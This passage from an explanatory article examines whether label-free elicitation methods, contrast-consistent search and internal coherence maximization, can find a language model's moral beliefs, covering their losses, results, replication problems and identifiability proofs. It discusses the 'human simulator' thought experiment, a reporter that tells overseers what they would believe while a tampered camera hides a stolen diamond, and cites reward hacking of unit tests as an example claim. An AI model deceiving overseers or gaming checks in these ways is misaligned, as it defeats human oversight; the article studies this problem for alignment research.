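# Searching language models for moral beliefs without labels, and whether consistency can identify moral truth

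## What would it mean to find a model's moral beliefs without labels?

Unsupervised elicitation is a family of methods for finding what an AI system represents as true without using labels, the answers that people attach to training examples. The methods use only the questions and what the system computes while it processes them. Researchers built them for questions of fact and other tasks with an agreed answer. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied one of them to moral questions, such as whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. They concluded that language models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning that can be brought out without teaching. The significance of that conclusion depends on what the method found.

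A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts its billions of internal settings, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing. The network processes a sentence in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or fragment of a word. Nobody designs these numbers, and a single one rarely has an obvious meaning.

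Taken together, a model's activations carry a good deal of information. Suppose a model processes a thousand film reviews, and a simple rule applied to its activations separates the favourable reviews from the hostile ones. Sentiment is then a feature of the activations, meaning a property of the input that one can read from them, and the rule is a probe. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by its own weight, add up the results and squash the total into a score between 0 and 1. In symbols, $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi + b)$, where $\phi$ is the list of activations, $\theta$ the list of the probe's weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the squashing function. Researchers usually find $\theta$ and $b$ by adjusting the probe until its scores match the labels on a set of examples. The language model does not change. A probe that works shows that the information is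 present in an easily readable form, but not that the model relies on it.

"Belief" has a modest sense in this literature. People disagree about whether a language model believes anything in the way a person does, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) leave the question open in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They care that something in the weights causes the model to make consistently successful predictions, and they would like access to it.

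### Why look inside at all

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* why a model's answers may not show what it represents as true. A model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions. If developers then train it to give answers that human raters approve of, it may learn to make errors that the raters cannot catch. Making the model more capable would not fix either problem, because both come from the training objective. Prompts can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. When the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before each new question, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, though most of the other models they tested held up.

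A probe doesn't rely on the model's output, but if it is fitted to labels, it still depends on the people who wrote them, including their mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues also raise the conceptual problem that nobody has a ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what we think it knows. A label on "Are cats mammals?" records a fact about cats, or a rater's opinion about cats, and nothing about the model.

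Good labels are even harder to get for moral questions. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that raters disagree about moral cases and that norms differ between societies and change over time, so any single answer key can be disputed. Unlike in arithmetic, it may be unclear what would count as an error in a moral answer key.

### The human simulator

The best-known account of how labels can go wrong is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. They imagine an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. Part of the system is a predictor, which forecasts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions. The owner looks at the forecast and approves the actions if the diamond is still on its pedestal. However, some action sequences lead to a picture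 of a safe diamond because somebody has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to forecast the picture correctly, but the owner sees only the picture.

So the owner adds a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it by labelling many easy cases, where they can tell what happened, hoping that it will also answer the hard ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every easy case, because people judge those cases correctly, so they earn identical scores in training. But if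 the diamond is gone and the tampering is too clever for people to detect, the direct translator answers "no" while the human simulator answers "yes".

If raters make systematic errors, the human simulator reproduces them and scores better than the direct translator, which loses points when its correct answers disagree with the labels.

Better-informed raters help less than one would expect. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault, trick the camera on purpose and then write the labels. Suppose a person might think of a hundred software vulnerabilities, and the operator exploits one that an observer, who checks only three, happens to miss. A reporter that copies the observer will get this case wrong, so training will select against it. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred, will fit the new labels perfectly and still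 fail when the AI system exploits physics that no human understands. However much the labels improve, a reporter can still fit them by simulating whoever wrote them.

This is a thought experiment about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to be sure that training won't produce the human simulator, but they do not claim that it will. Their report includes several proposals for making the direct translator more likely. Christiano put the chance that the problem is solvable even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

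If citizens of Athens in the fourth century BC could train a reporter of this kind to answer moral questions, they would label the cases they felt confident about, such as breaking an oath, robbing a guest, or letting one's parents starve. Two readouts would fit these labels equally well. One reports whatever the underlying model represents as right and wrong, if it represents any such thing apart from people's opinions. The other reports what an Athenian citizen would conclude, including that it is not wrong to own another person. Using more thoughtful raters would not obviously have helped, since Aristotle defended slavery too.

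*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an Astral Codex Ten post explaining the problem to lay readers, has a joke with the same structure. A system has learned to give whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe. The questioner asks it for an important superintelligent insight and is delighted to hear that all problems are the fault of the people he already dislikes.

The diamond still differs from the slave in an important way, because somebody can walk into the vault and see whether the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues rely on this when they limit themselves to "narrow elicitation", which covers questions that people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was going on. As an example of what this leaves out, they describe an AI that represents flu as caused by viruses while its human overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad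 air. The overseers' idea of miasma is too confused for most questions about it to have a clear right answer, so failing to give one is not a flaw in an elicitation method.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" places the question "How good are the consequences of action A?" well outside narrow elicitation. It proposes asking the AI only for plain facts about the near future, such as whether a person was fed or whether anyone harmed her, and leaving the hard evaluative questions to later, wiser versions of the people concerned. Burns and colleagues likewise limit their method to questions with a well-defined answer. Anyone who applies these methods to ethics is going beyond the limits their inventors set, and has to explain what the methods would be tracking there.

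### Four things a moral readout might track

Suppose a label-free method returns a probe, or a set of answers, that looks sensible across many moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. At least four different things could explain this result.

It may track majority opinion, which in most countries permits eating meat. Text written by people contains a lot of evidence about what people approve of, so representing that approval would help a model predict text. The existing datasets also largely record what people approve of. The Commonsense Norm Bank, one of the two main sources of moral questions that Alizadeh and colleagues use, holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, and its creators released it explicitly as a description of what the participants thought. Which majority a dataset reflects depends on who contributed to it. English-speaking workers in the United States,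 Canada and the United Kingdom wrote the short scenarios in ETHICS, the other main source.

Another possibility is the view of a persona, a speaker or character whose opinions the model can imitate. A vegan campaigner and a cattle farmer give opposite answers about meat, and a model that predicts both of them well must represent something about each. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, since representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help anyone predict text from the internet. Perhaps the most worrying persona is a polite and reasonable assistant, because its opinions are easily mistaken for the model's own. It is disputed whether a model has a moral view of its own, apart from those of the speakers it can imitate.

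The readout might also follow the verdicts of an ethical theory. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so it implies that eating the meat of farm animals is wrong if their suffering counts and outweighs the pleasure of the meals. A deontological theory, which starts from duties and rights, may reach the same verdict or the opposite one, depending on whether animals have rights. A model trained on philosophers' books could represent what each theory implies without favouring any of them. ETHICS sorts its more than 130,000 scenarios under five headings: justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Its answers also come from people. Several raters judged the items, and the benchmark includes only those on which enough of them agreed (four out of five, for example). Its "utilitarianism" labels are therefore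 closer to ordinary people's agreement about which experience is more pleasant than to the considered verdicts of the theory.

The fourth candidate is moral truth, if there is any. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. On this view, slavery in Athens was wrong even if every citizen approved of it, and the Athenians were mistaken in roughly the way people were once mistaken about the causes of flu. Some philosophers reject realism. They may think that moral judgments express attitudes and don't describe anything, that they are true only relative to a society or a standpoint, or that they are meant to describe moral facts but all fail, because there are none. If realism is false, there may be no fourth candidate, or it may be the same as one of the other three. If realism is true, it is still unclear whether anything in a model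 trained to predict human writing would correspond to moral truth, rather than to what humans have written about it.

### Identifiability

Several candidates can fit the same evidence. Suppose two thermometers hang side by side on a garden wall. One works, and the other has a fault that stops it from showing anything above 25 degrees. Somebody notes the temperature once a day from November to March, always from the same thermometer, but forgets to write down which. Both thermometers show the same figure on each of those 151 days, so nobody can tell from the notes which one was used.

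Which thermometer the diarist used is not identifiable from the notebook, and a second winter of entries would not help. In general, a feature is identifiable when the data and the assumptions together rule out every rival to it. More formally, let $D$ be the questions in the data and $Q$ all the questions one cares about, and fix a set of candidate features and a list of conditions that the right one must meet. A feature $f$ that meets the conditions on $D$ is identifiable if every other candidate that also meets them on $D$ gives the same answers as $f$ on all of $Q$. Identifiability therefore depends on the assumptions as well as the data. Entries from a hot July might settle which thermometer the diarist used, and so would a reliable witness who remembers it.

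Suppose next that the owner keeps both thermometers and only wants to know which one to trust. In July one shows 25 degrees and the other 31. Someone who didn't know about the fault couldn't tell from these readings which thermometer was wrong. They would need to check the thermometers against a temperature known by other means, such as that of a healthy person's armpit.

Christiano and colleagues' two reporters are like these thermometers in winter, because labels from easy cases fit both of them. A label-free method has the questions but no answers, so it needs some condition other than agreement with labels. Researchers have mainly used logical consistency, which requires that a statement and its denial not both be true. Contrast-consistent search, the 2022 method of Burns and colleagues, applies this condition to scores that a probe computes from activations. Internal coherence maximization,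 the 2025 method that Alizadeh and colleagues adopted, applies it to whole sets of answers and combines it with a measure of how well the model can predict each answer from the rest.

Burns and colleagues chose consistency because they expected few features of a language model other than truth to have it. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the beliefs of any simulated agent will tend to be consistent too. Examples are especially easy to find in ethics. If majority opinion holds that eating meat is acceptable, it also rejects the claim that eating meat is unacceptable. The farmer's view, the utilitarian verdict and the moral truth, if there is one, are consistent in the same way. Consistency alone therefore can't distinguish these four, and the question is what else could.

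## How do contrast-consistent search and internal coherence maximization work?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with a list of yes-or-no questions without their answers. Burns and colleagues wrote each question twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No", so that "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" formed a contrast pair. Exactly one text in each pair is true, and the method doesn't require knowing which. It also works for any two mutually exclusive answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

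The researchers run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each. This gives two lists of numbers per question, $\phi(x^+)$ for the text ending in "Yes" and $\phi(x^-)$ for the text ending in "No".

One text in the pair is true and the other false, but they also end in different words. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give every pair confident, opposite scores and would answer yes to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the two halves separately. They average the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation has the values 9 and 11 in the "Yes" texts of two questions, and 3 and 1 in their "No" texts. The averages are 10 and 2. After the subtraction, the first question has −1 and +1, and the second has +1 and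 −1. This removes the large gap between the halves, which came from the last word, and leaves a difference between the questions.

If "yes" were the right answer to nearly every question, subtracting the averages would also remove most of the difference between true and false. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to prevent this, but balancing them requires knowing the answers. Researchers whose moral questions have no agreed answers need another way to balance their datasets.

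### The loss

The linear probe gives each normalised list a score $p$. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the contrast pairs:

$$L = [\,p(\text{yes}) - (1 - p(\text{no}))\,]^2 + \min(p(\text{yes}),\, p(\text{no}))^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. A probe that gives every text a score of 0.5 would satisfy this term but be useless. The second term, the confidence loss, is small only when at least one of the two scores is close to zero.

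Suppose a probe scores "Are cats mammals? Yes" at 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" at 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent, but the confidence loss brings the total to 0.25. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 are contradictory because the two answers can't both be true. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64, the confidence loss is 0.81, and the total is 1.45.

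By the same formula, a probe that scores both texts at 0.1 has a loss of only 0.65, although it is just as inconsistent. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to favor low scores, and they use a symmetrical version that gives both cases a loss of 0.65.

Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as expressing the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. This is harmless for statements about cats, but in a moral dilemma the term pushes the probe towards a definite verdict whether or not there is one.

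The researchers train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the one with the lowest loss. To answer a new question, they average the score for "yes" with one minus the score for "no". In the first example this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is yes.

### Which end means "true"

The CCS loss does not distinguish truth from falsehood. It is zero for a probe that scores the true text of every pair at 1 and the false text at 0, and also for a probe that reverses these scores and gets every question wrong. CCS finds a line through activation space along which the questions are spread out, but it does not determine which end of the line represents truth.

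For their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the probe's two ends on the test questions and reported the better accuracy. This takes one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to avoid using labels for this, in principle, if the model can represent "and" and "or". Suppose the probe puts two statements at opposite ends. One must then be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The end where the "and" statement lands is therefore the false end.

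A probe that got every moral question backwards would still sort acts into two groups, with kidnapping in one and returning a lost wallet in the other. Most people would be happy to identify the group of wrong acts by finding the one that contains kidnapping. But the judgment that kidnapping is wrong is itself a moral label, even if a very uncontroversial one.

### What CCS achieved

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, using six language models released between 2019 and 2021. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting articles by topic, choosing the sensible ending of a story, and answering questions about a passage. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, training on 60% of them and testing on the rest.

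CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting, which asks the model directly, without worked examples, and takes the answer it makes more probable. The prompting result includes an adjustment that made each answer come up equally often. These averages leave out one of the six models, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of what such a probe could read from the activations.

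CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as prompting was. Adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy under prompting by almost ten points, but its accuracy with CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is weakened by a footnote, according to which correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt and not from the wrong answers.

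The 71% accuracy should be judged against a baseline higher than the 50% expected from guessing. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) measured the accuracy of probes with random weights and no training, which averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Their scores are raised by reporting accuracy for whichever way of reading a probe's output works better, so a random probe that is right 25% of the time counts as being right 75% of the time. CCS was still clearly better than the random probes on these datasets.

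Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe's direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. So at least 20 directions separated true from false answers about equally well, and the loss gave little reason to prefer one. One of the inventors of CCS replied in the comments that they had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that the number matters little if all 20 sort the questions into roughly the same two groups. This reply applies only to questions on which the directions agree.

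Roger also checked whether the probes satisfied the loss on questions they had not been trained on. A probe that always gave 0.4 would have a loss of 0.2, the lowest possible for a constant score. Some trained probes had a higher loss than this on the test questions because they confidently scored both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. They still often answered correctly. CCS can evidently be accurate even when its probe is inconsistent, so it is unclear what consistency contributes.

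### Does the consistency term do anything?

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method on the same contrast pairs, without a consistency loss. For each question, they subtracted the normalised activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most, and answered each question according to which side of zero it fell on along that direction. This method's accuracy was 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS.

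Emmons pointed out in 2023 that simple methods of this kind did 97–98% as well as CCS in the original experiments, so most of CCS's performance seemed to come from the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. In their tests on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, PCA performed well and depended less on the random starting point than CCS did.

It would be too quick to conclude that consistency plays no part. Take any direction, and call the positions of a question's two texts along it $u$ and $v$. Normalisation has made the averages of $u$ and $v$ zero, so the variance of the difference is

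$$\mathrm{Var}(u - v) = E[u^2] + E[v^2] - 2E[uv]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last one adds to the total when $u$ and $v$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair at 2 and −2 contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, and a pair at 2 and 2 contributes nothing. PCA on contrast pairs therefore favours directions that are both confident and consistent, without anyone writing either condition into a loss. Emmons's comparison suggests that the special loss adds little to what the pairs already provide.

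Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the confidence and consistency terms separately. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 2, using five datasets on which CCS did well, with accuracies from 87% to 100%. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term.

The confidence term seems to do more than rule out the useless probe that scores everything at 0.5. Schouten and Bloem ruled that probe out in two other ways, by fixing the length of the probe's list of weights and by removing directions in which the data don't vary at all, but accuracy did not recover. Their explanation is that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. Scores near 0 or 1 are easiest to obtain where the activations are widely spread, and probes trained on this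 term alone pointed largely along the first principal component. Consistency is easy to achieve without this spread, because along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every text scores about 0.5 and every pair is trivially consistent.

CCS tends to find the feature that varies most between the halves of the contrast pairs. Often that is truth, because the experimenter built the pairs to differ in truth and in little else. But Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss equally well, so the probe may find a different feature if it is more salient, meaning that it stands out more strongly in the activations.

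### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted a stronger condition than logical consistency. The group included Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels, one for each item in a dataset, that don't contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from one another. It doesn't train a probe.

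The method turns every task into claims that are true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". To measure how well the labels predict one another, it takes out one claim's label and gives the model all the other claims with their labels as examples. It then reads off the probability that the model assigns to the missing label. Repeating this for every claim and adding up the logarithms gives the mutual predictability of the whole set:

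$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims})$$

Here $D$ is the labelled dataset, $x_i$ a claim and $y_i$ its label. The best possible value is zero, reached when the model can predict every missing label with certainty. The model has been pretrained on text but not trained further to be an assistant.

Mutual predictability has an easy solution that is worthless, namely to call every claim true. After a long run of "true", another "true" is highly predictable. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty $I(D)$, which counts the contradictions in the set. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, for example, and if A is better than B then B is not better than A. The total score is

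$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that sets the weight of predictability against the penalty.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

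Claims 1 and 2 must get opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The following table uses invented probabilities to show how the calculation works with $\alpha = 1$. The penalty counts each clash twice because the formula includes each pair of claims in both orders.

| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Predictability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
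| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The all-true set is the most predictable, but it loses because it contains contradictions. The third set has no contradictions but follows no single idea, since it labels lying wrong and cheating acceptable. The second set is the exact reverse of the first and equally orderly. CCS could not have told the first and second sets apart, but ICM can, because it attaches the ordinary words "true" and "false" to claims about harmlessness, and the model has learned from human text how people use these words. ICM therefore relies on common usage to determine which set has the labels the right way round. For a claim like "eating meat is wrong", the common usage of "wrong" may itself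 be in dispute.

### The search

A thousand claims can be labelled in more ways than any computer could check, so ICM searches for a good set of labels step by step. It starts with eight claims labelled at random. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current set, and repairs any contradictions this causes. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has about an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and about 21% at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a set of labels that no single change could improve.

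The repairs are necessary because the penalty alone is weak. With $\alpha$ set to 50, the value Wen and colleagues usually use, the sensible labels in the table would score −21.1 and the all-true set −14.3, so the all-true set would win. To avoid this, when two labels contradict each other, the search tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.

Even when Wen and colleagues made all eight initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search can return to earlier claims and relabel them.

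### Results of ICM

Once the search had produced labels, Wen and colleagues trained the model further on them and tested it on new items. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are correct. In GSM8K, it checks solutions to school mathematics problems, and in Alpaca, it judges which of two assistant responses is more helpful and harmless. The researchers used Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

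| Task | ICM | Same model trained on people's labels or reference answers | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

CCS had every advantage in this comparison, since its figures are the best over all layers of the model and over both ways round.

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to ethics because its labels are human judgments, not arithmetic facts. Each training label came from one person, while the "correct" test answers were the majority verdicts of four people. ICM's 68% therefore means that it agreed with the majority of a small panel more often than a model trained on individual judgments did. That is a real achievement, but agreement with a panel of people is poor evidence that a method has got beyond human opinion.

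Wen and colleagues also tested whether ICM could draw out an ability in which the model exceeds human judges, using a task with known answers. They took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five hired annotators got 60% right. ICM got about 80%, roughly the same as training on the true answers.

They also tried the method on a commercial scale. Starting from the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, they used a faster variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of outputs according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on these labels and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant the same way, using human labels. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus scored the two about equally on average. The assistant trained without human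 labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In the first version of the work, summarised in *Unsupervised Elicitation* on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they had built an assistant on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it beat its human-supervised counterpart. With the stronger model, the assistant trained without human labels lost this advantage, and the reward model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs was on average more accurate than the one trained by ICM.

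ICM's most instructive result is its failure to find an invented preference for poems about the sun. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", counted that one as better, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A preference for sun poems is consistent, and a model that had noticed the rule could easily have predicted the labels from one another. But the model's training hadn't associated the sun with "better poem", so the search didn't find the rule. The same might happen with moral views that are unusual or ahead of their time. If the correct moral view isn't salient to the model, we shouldn't expect ICM to find it.

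### Why it works when it works

Two further experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability matters much more than consistency. When they removed the contradiction rules, results on TruthfulQA got only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every claim the same label. They conclude that the rules mainly keep the search away from worthless solutions. In CCS the consistency term also seems to matter less than the confidence term, although the two methods have little else in common.

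In the other experiment, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given ICM's labels as examples did much better than models given the corrupted ones. ICM's errors presumably fit the model's own understanding of the task, while random errors teach it nothing. This helps accuracy on a benchmark, but it also means that the errors form a pattern, so a person looking for inconsistencies would have a hard time spotting them.

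In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory in which the "supervision" comes from the text the model was pretrained on. They start with the joint probability the model assigns to a set of answers, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The set's coherence is the log of this probability, so the most coherent set is the one the model can encode in the fewest bits. They prove that, among methods that prefer short descriptions, measuring length with the pretrained model gives the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy, provided that the model is the best available approximation to the process that generated the true answers.

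That condition is reasonable for school mathematics, where the sums in written text are mostly correct. For ethics, it amounts to assuming that the distribution of human writing is a good guide to moral truth.

Unlike this ideal, ICM predicts each label from all the others, so no label has to be probable by itself. Suppose a model gives two claims a 99% chance of both being false and a 1% chance of both being true, with almost no chance of one being true without the other. The chain gives "both true" a score of about −4.6 and "both false" a score close to zero. In ICM's calculation, each label is nearly certain once the other is given, so both pairs of labels score close to zero. A closed set of claims that support each other can therefore score well however implausible it is as a whole. Qiu and colleagues connect this with an old worry about reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's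 name for the state reached by adjusting moral principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Some philosophers have objected that letting beliefs support each other in both directions is circular.

### The re-examination

In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a study that tried to identify which parts of ICM produce its results. Fabien Roger worked on both this study and the original ICM study. They replaced the search with much simpler procedures and found that these performed almost as well as training on correct labels.

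One procedure showed the model a few examples with random labels. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within a percentage point of that reached with correctly labelled examples. Four such examples improved on plain prompting by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. Since random labels carry no information about the right answers, they presumably helped by showing the model what kind of task it was. Another procedure, bootstrapping, used the model's own predictions as examples for the next round of predictions. Further training on the model's plain answers, with contradictions removed, nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

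Whether a method matches human supervision also depends on how many labelled examples the supervision uses. The GSM8K and Alpaca datasets contain over ten times as many as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on all of them, accuracy rose by about 10 points, while the simple label-free procedures mostly gained nothing from the extra questions. They did not test whether ICM would gain from them.

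They also suspect that the TruthfulQA score is inflated. The consistency rule there used the answer key to require that answers with the same correct label receive the same label. If a question has several wrong answers and one is absurd, recognising that one is enough to label all of them correctly. A method that is supposed to use no labels would then be getting some of them indirectly.

The most serious difficulty came when Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM itself, using the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. On the author-gender task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. Stopping the search at its peak would be cheating, because finding the peak requires the correct labels. Other researchers told Shrivastava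 and colleagues of similar problems. Wen and colleagues were sceptical of their own results at first, and they report that one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another model. So far, the original team's runs support the published accuracies but this outside attempt does not, and that uncertainty extends to work that builds on ICM, such as Alizadeh and colleagues' work on moral questions.

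The method is also slow. Each step requires a prediction for every claim labelled so far, so doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the work. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues think the benchmarks are too easy to show that simple methods have solved the problem, because the datasets are balanced, no prevalent feature is more salient than the truth, and every item has an objectively correct answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations on such data can overestimate label-free methods, which do worse when another feature is more salient than the truth. A set of moral questions could easily lack all three properties.

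## Can logical consistency single out moral truth?

Consistency alone can't single out moral truth, because CCS only compares the two halves of each contrast pair and never links one question to another. Farquhar and colleagues proved this in two short theorems, which hold for yes-or-no questions on any subject. Six moral questions are enough to show how the proofs work. The answers in the table are simplified for illustration and don't come from a survey.

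| Is it wrong to… | Most people | Utilitarian | Strict Kantian | Vegan campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill one patient for organs that would save five others? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| lie to a would-be murderer about where his victim is hiding? | no | no | yes | no |
| eat meat? | no | yes | no | yes |
| break a promise in order to do slightly more good? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| take an expensive holiday instead of paying to save a stranger's life? | no | yes | no | no |
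| kidnap a child for ransom? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The utilitarian here counts only the lives and pleasures directly at stake, and ignores side effects such as patients becoming afraid of hospitals. The Kantian follows Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1797 that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is. The vegan campaigner is a persona with otherwise ordinary opinions. If moral realism is true and each question has an answer, the moral truth is also a column of six answers. It may be one of these four columns or one that nobody has ever defended.

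### Every column has zero loss

The first theorem is that any yes-or-no feature of the questions gives a probe with the best possible CCS loss. Call the feature $h$, and let $h(q)$ be 1 if the answer to question $q$ is yes and 0 if it is no. It can be any rule at all, including one that somebody made by tossing a coin for each question. Now take the probe that scores the "Yes" text of each question at $h(q)$ and the "No" text at $1 - h(q)$. Putting these scores into the two terms of the loss gives

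$$[\,h - (1 - (1 - h))\,]^2 = [\,h - h\,]^2 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0.$$

The second expression is zero because $h$ is either 0 or 1, so either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always 0. The loss can't go below zero, so no probe does better. The probe's answer to a question is the average of $h$ and $1 - (1 - h)$, which is $h$, so the probe reproduces the feature exactly.

In the vegan's column, for example, the text "Is it wrong to eat meat? Yes" scores 1 and the same question with "No" scores 0. In the Kantian's column the scores are reversed, and the loss is zero in both cases. Six yes-or-no questions have $2^6 = 64$ possible columns of answers, and all 64 have zero loss, including the one in which kidnapping is not wrong and the other five acts are.

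Consistency excludes only labellings that contradict themselves within a question. The six questions produce twelve texts, which could be labelled true or false in $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways if each label were independent of the rest. Consistency and confidence together leave 64. Each of the other 4,032 labellings makes "Yes" and "No" both true or both false on at least one question. The loss does not connect answers to different questions, such as the ones about organs and promises.

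### Turning one probe into another

The second theorem applies even to real probes, which never score exactly 0 or 1 because the squashing function only approaches these values. It shows that any probe can be turned into a probe for an arbitrary feature without changing its loss. A real probe that tracks the truth therefore need not have a lower loss than one that tracks something else.

The theorem uses Farquhar and colleagues' symmetrical, or corrected, version of the loss, in which the confidence term is

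$$\min\{\,p(\text{yes}),\; p(\text{no}),\; 1 - p(\text{yes}),\; 1 - p(\text{no})\,\}^2,$$

which gives a total loss of 1 both to a probe that scores the two halves of a pair at 0 and to one that scores them at 1. Under the original loss, the second probe's total would be 2.

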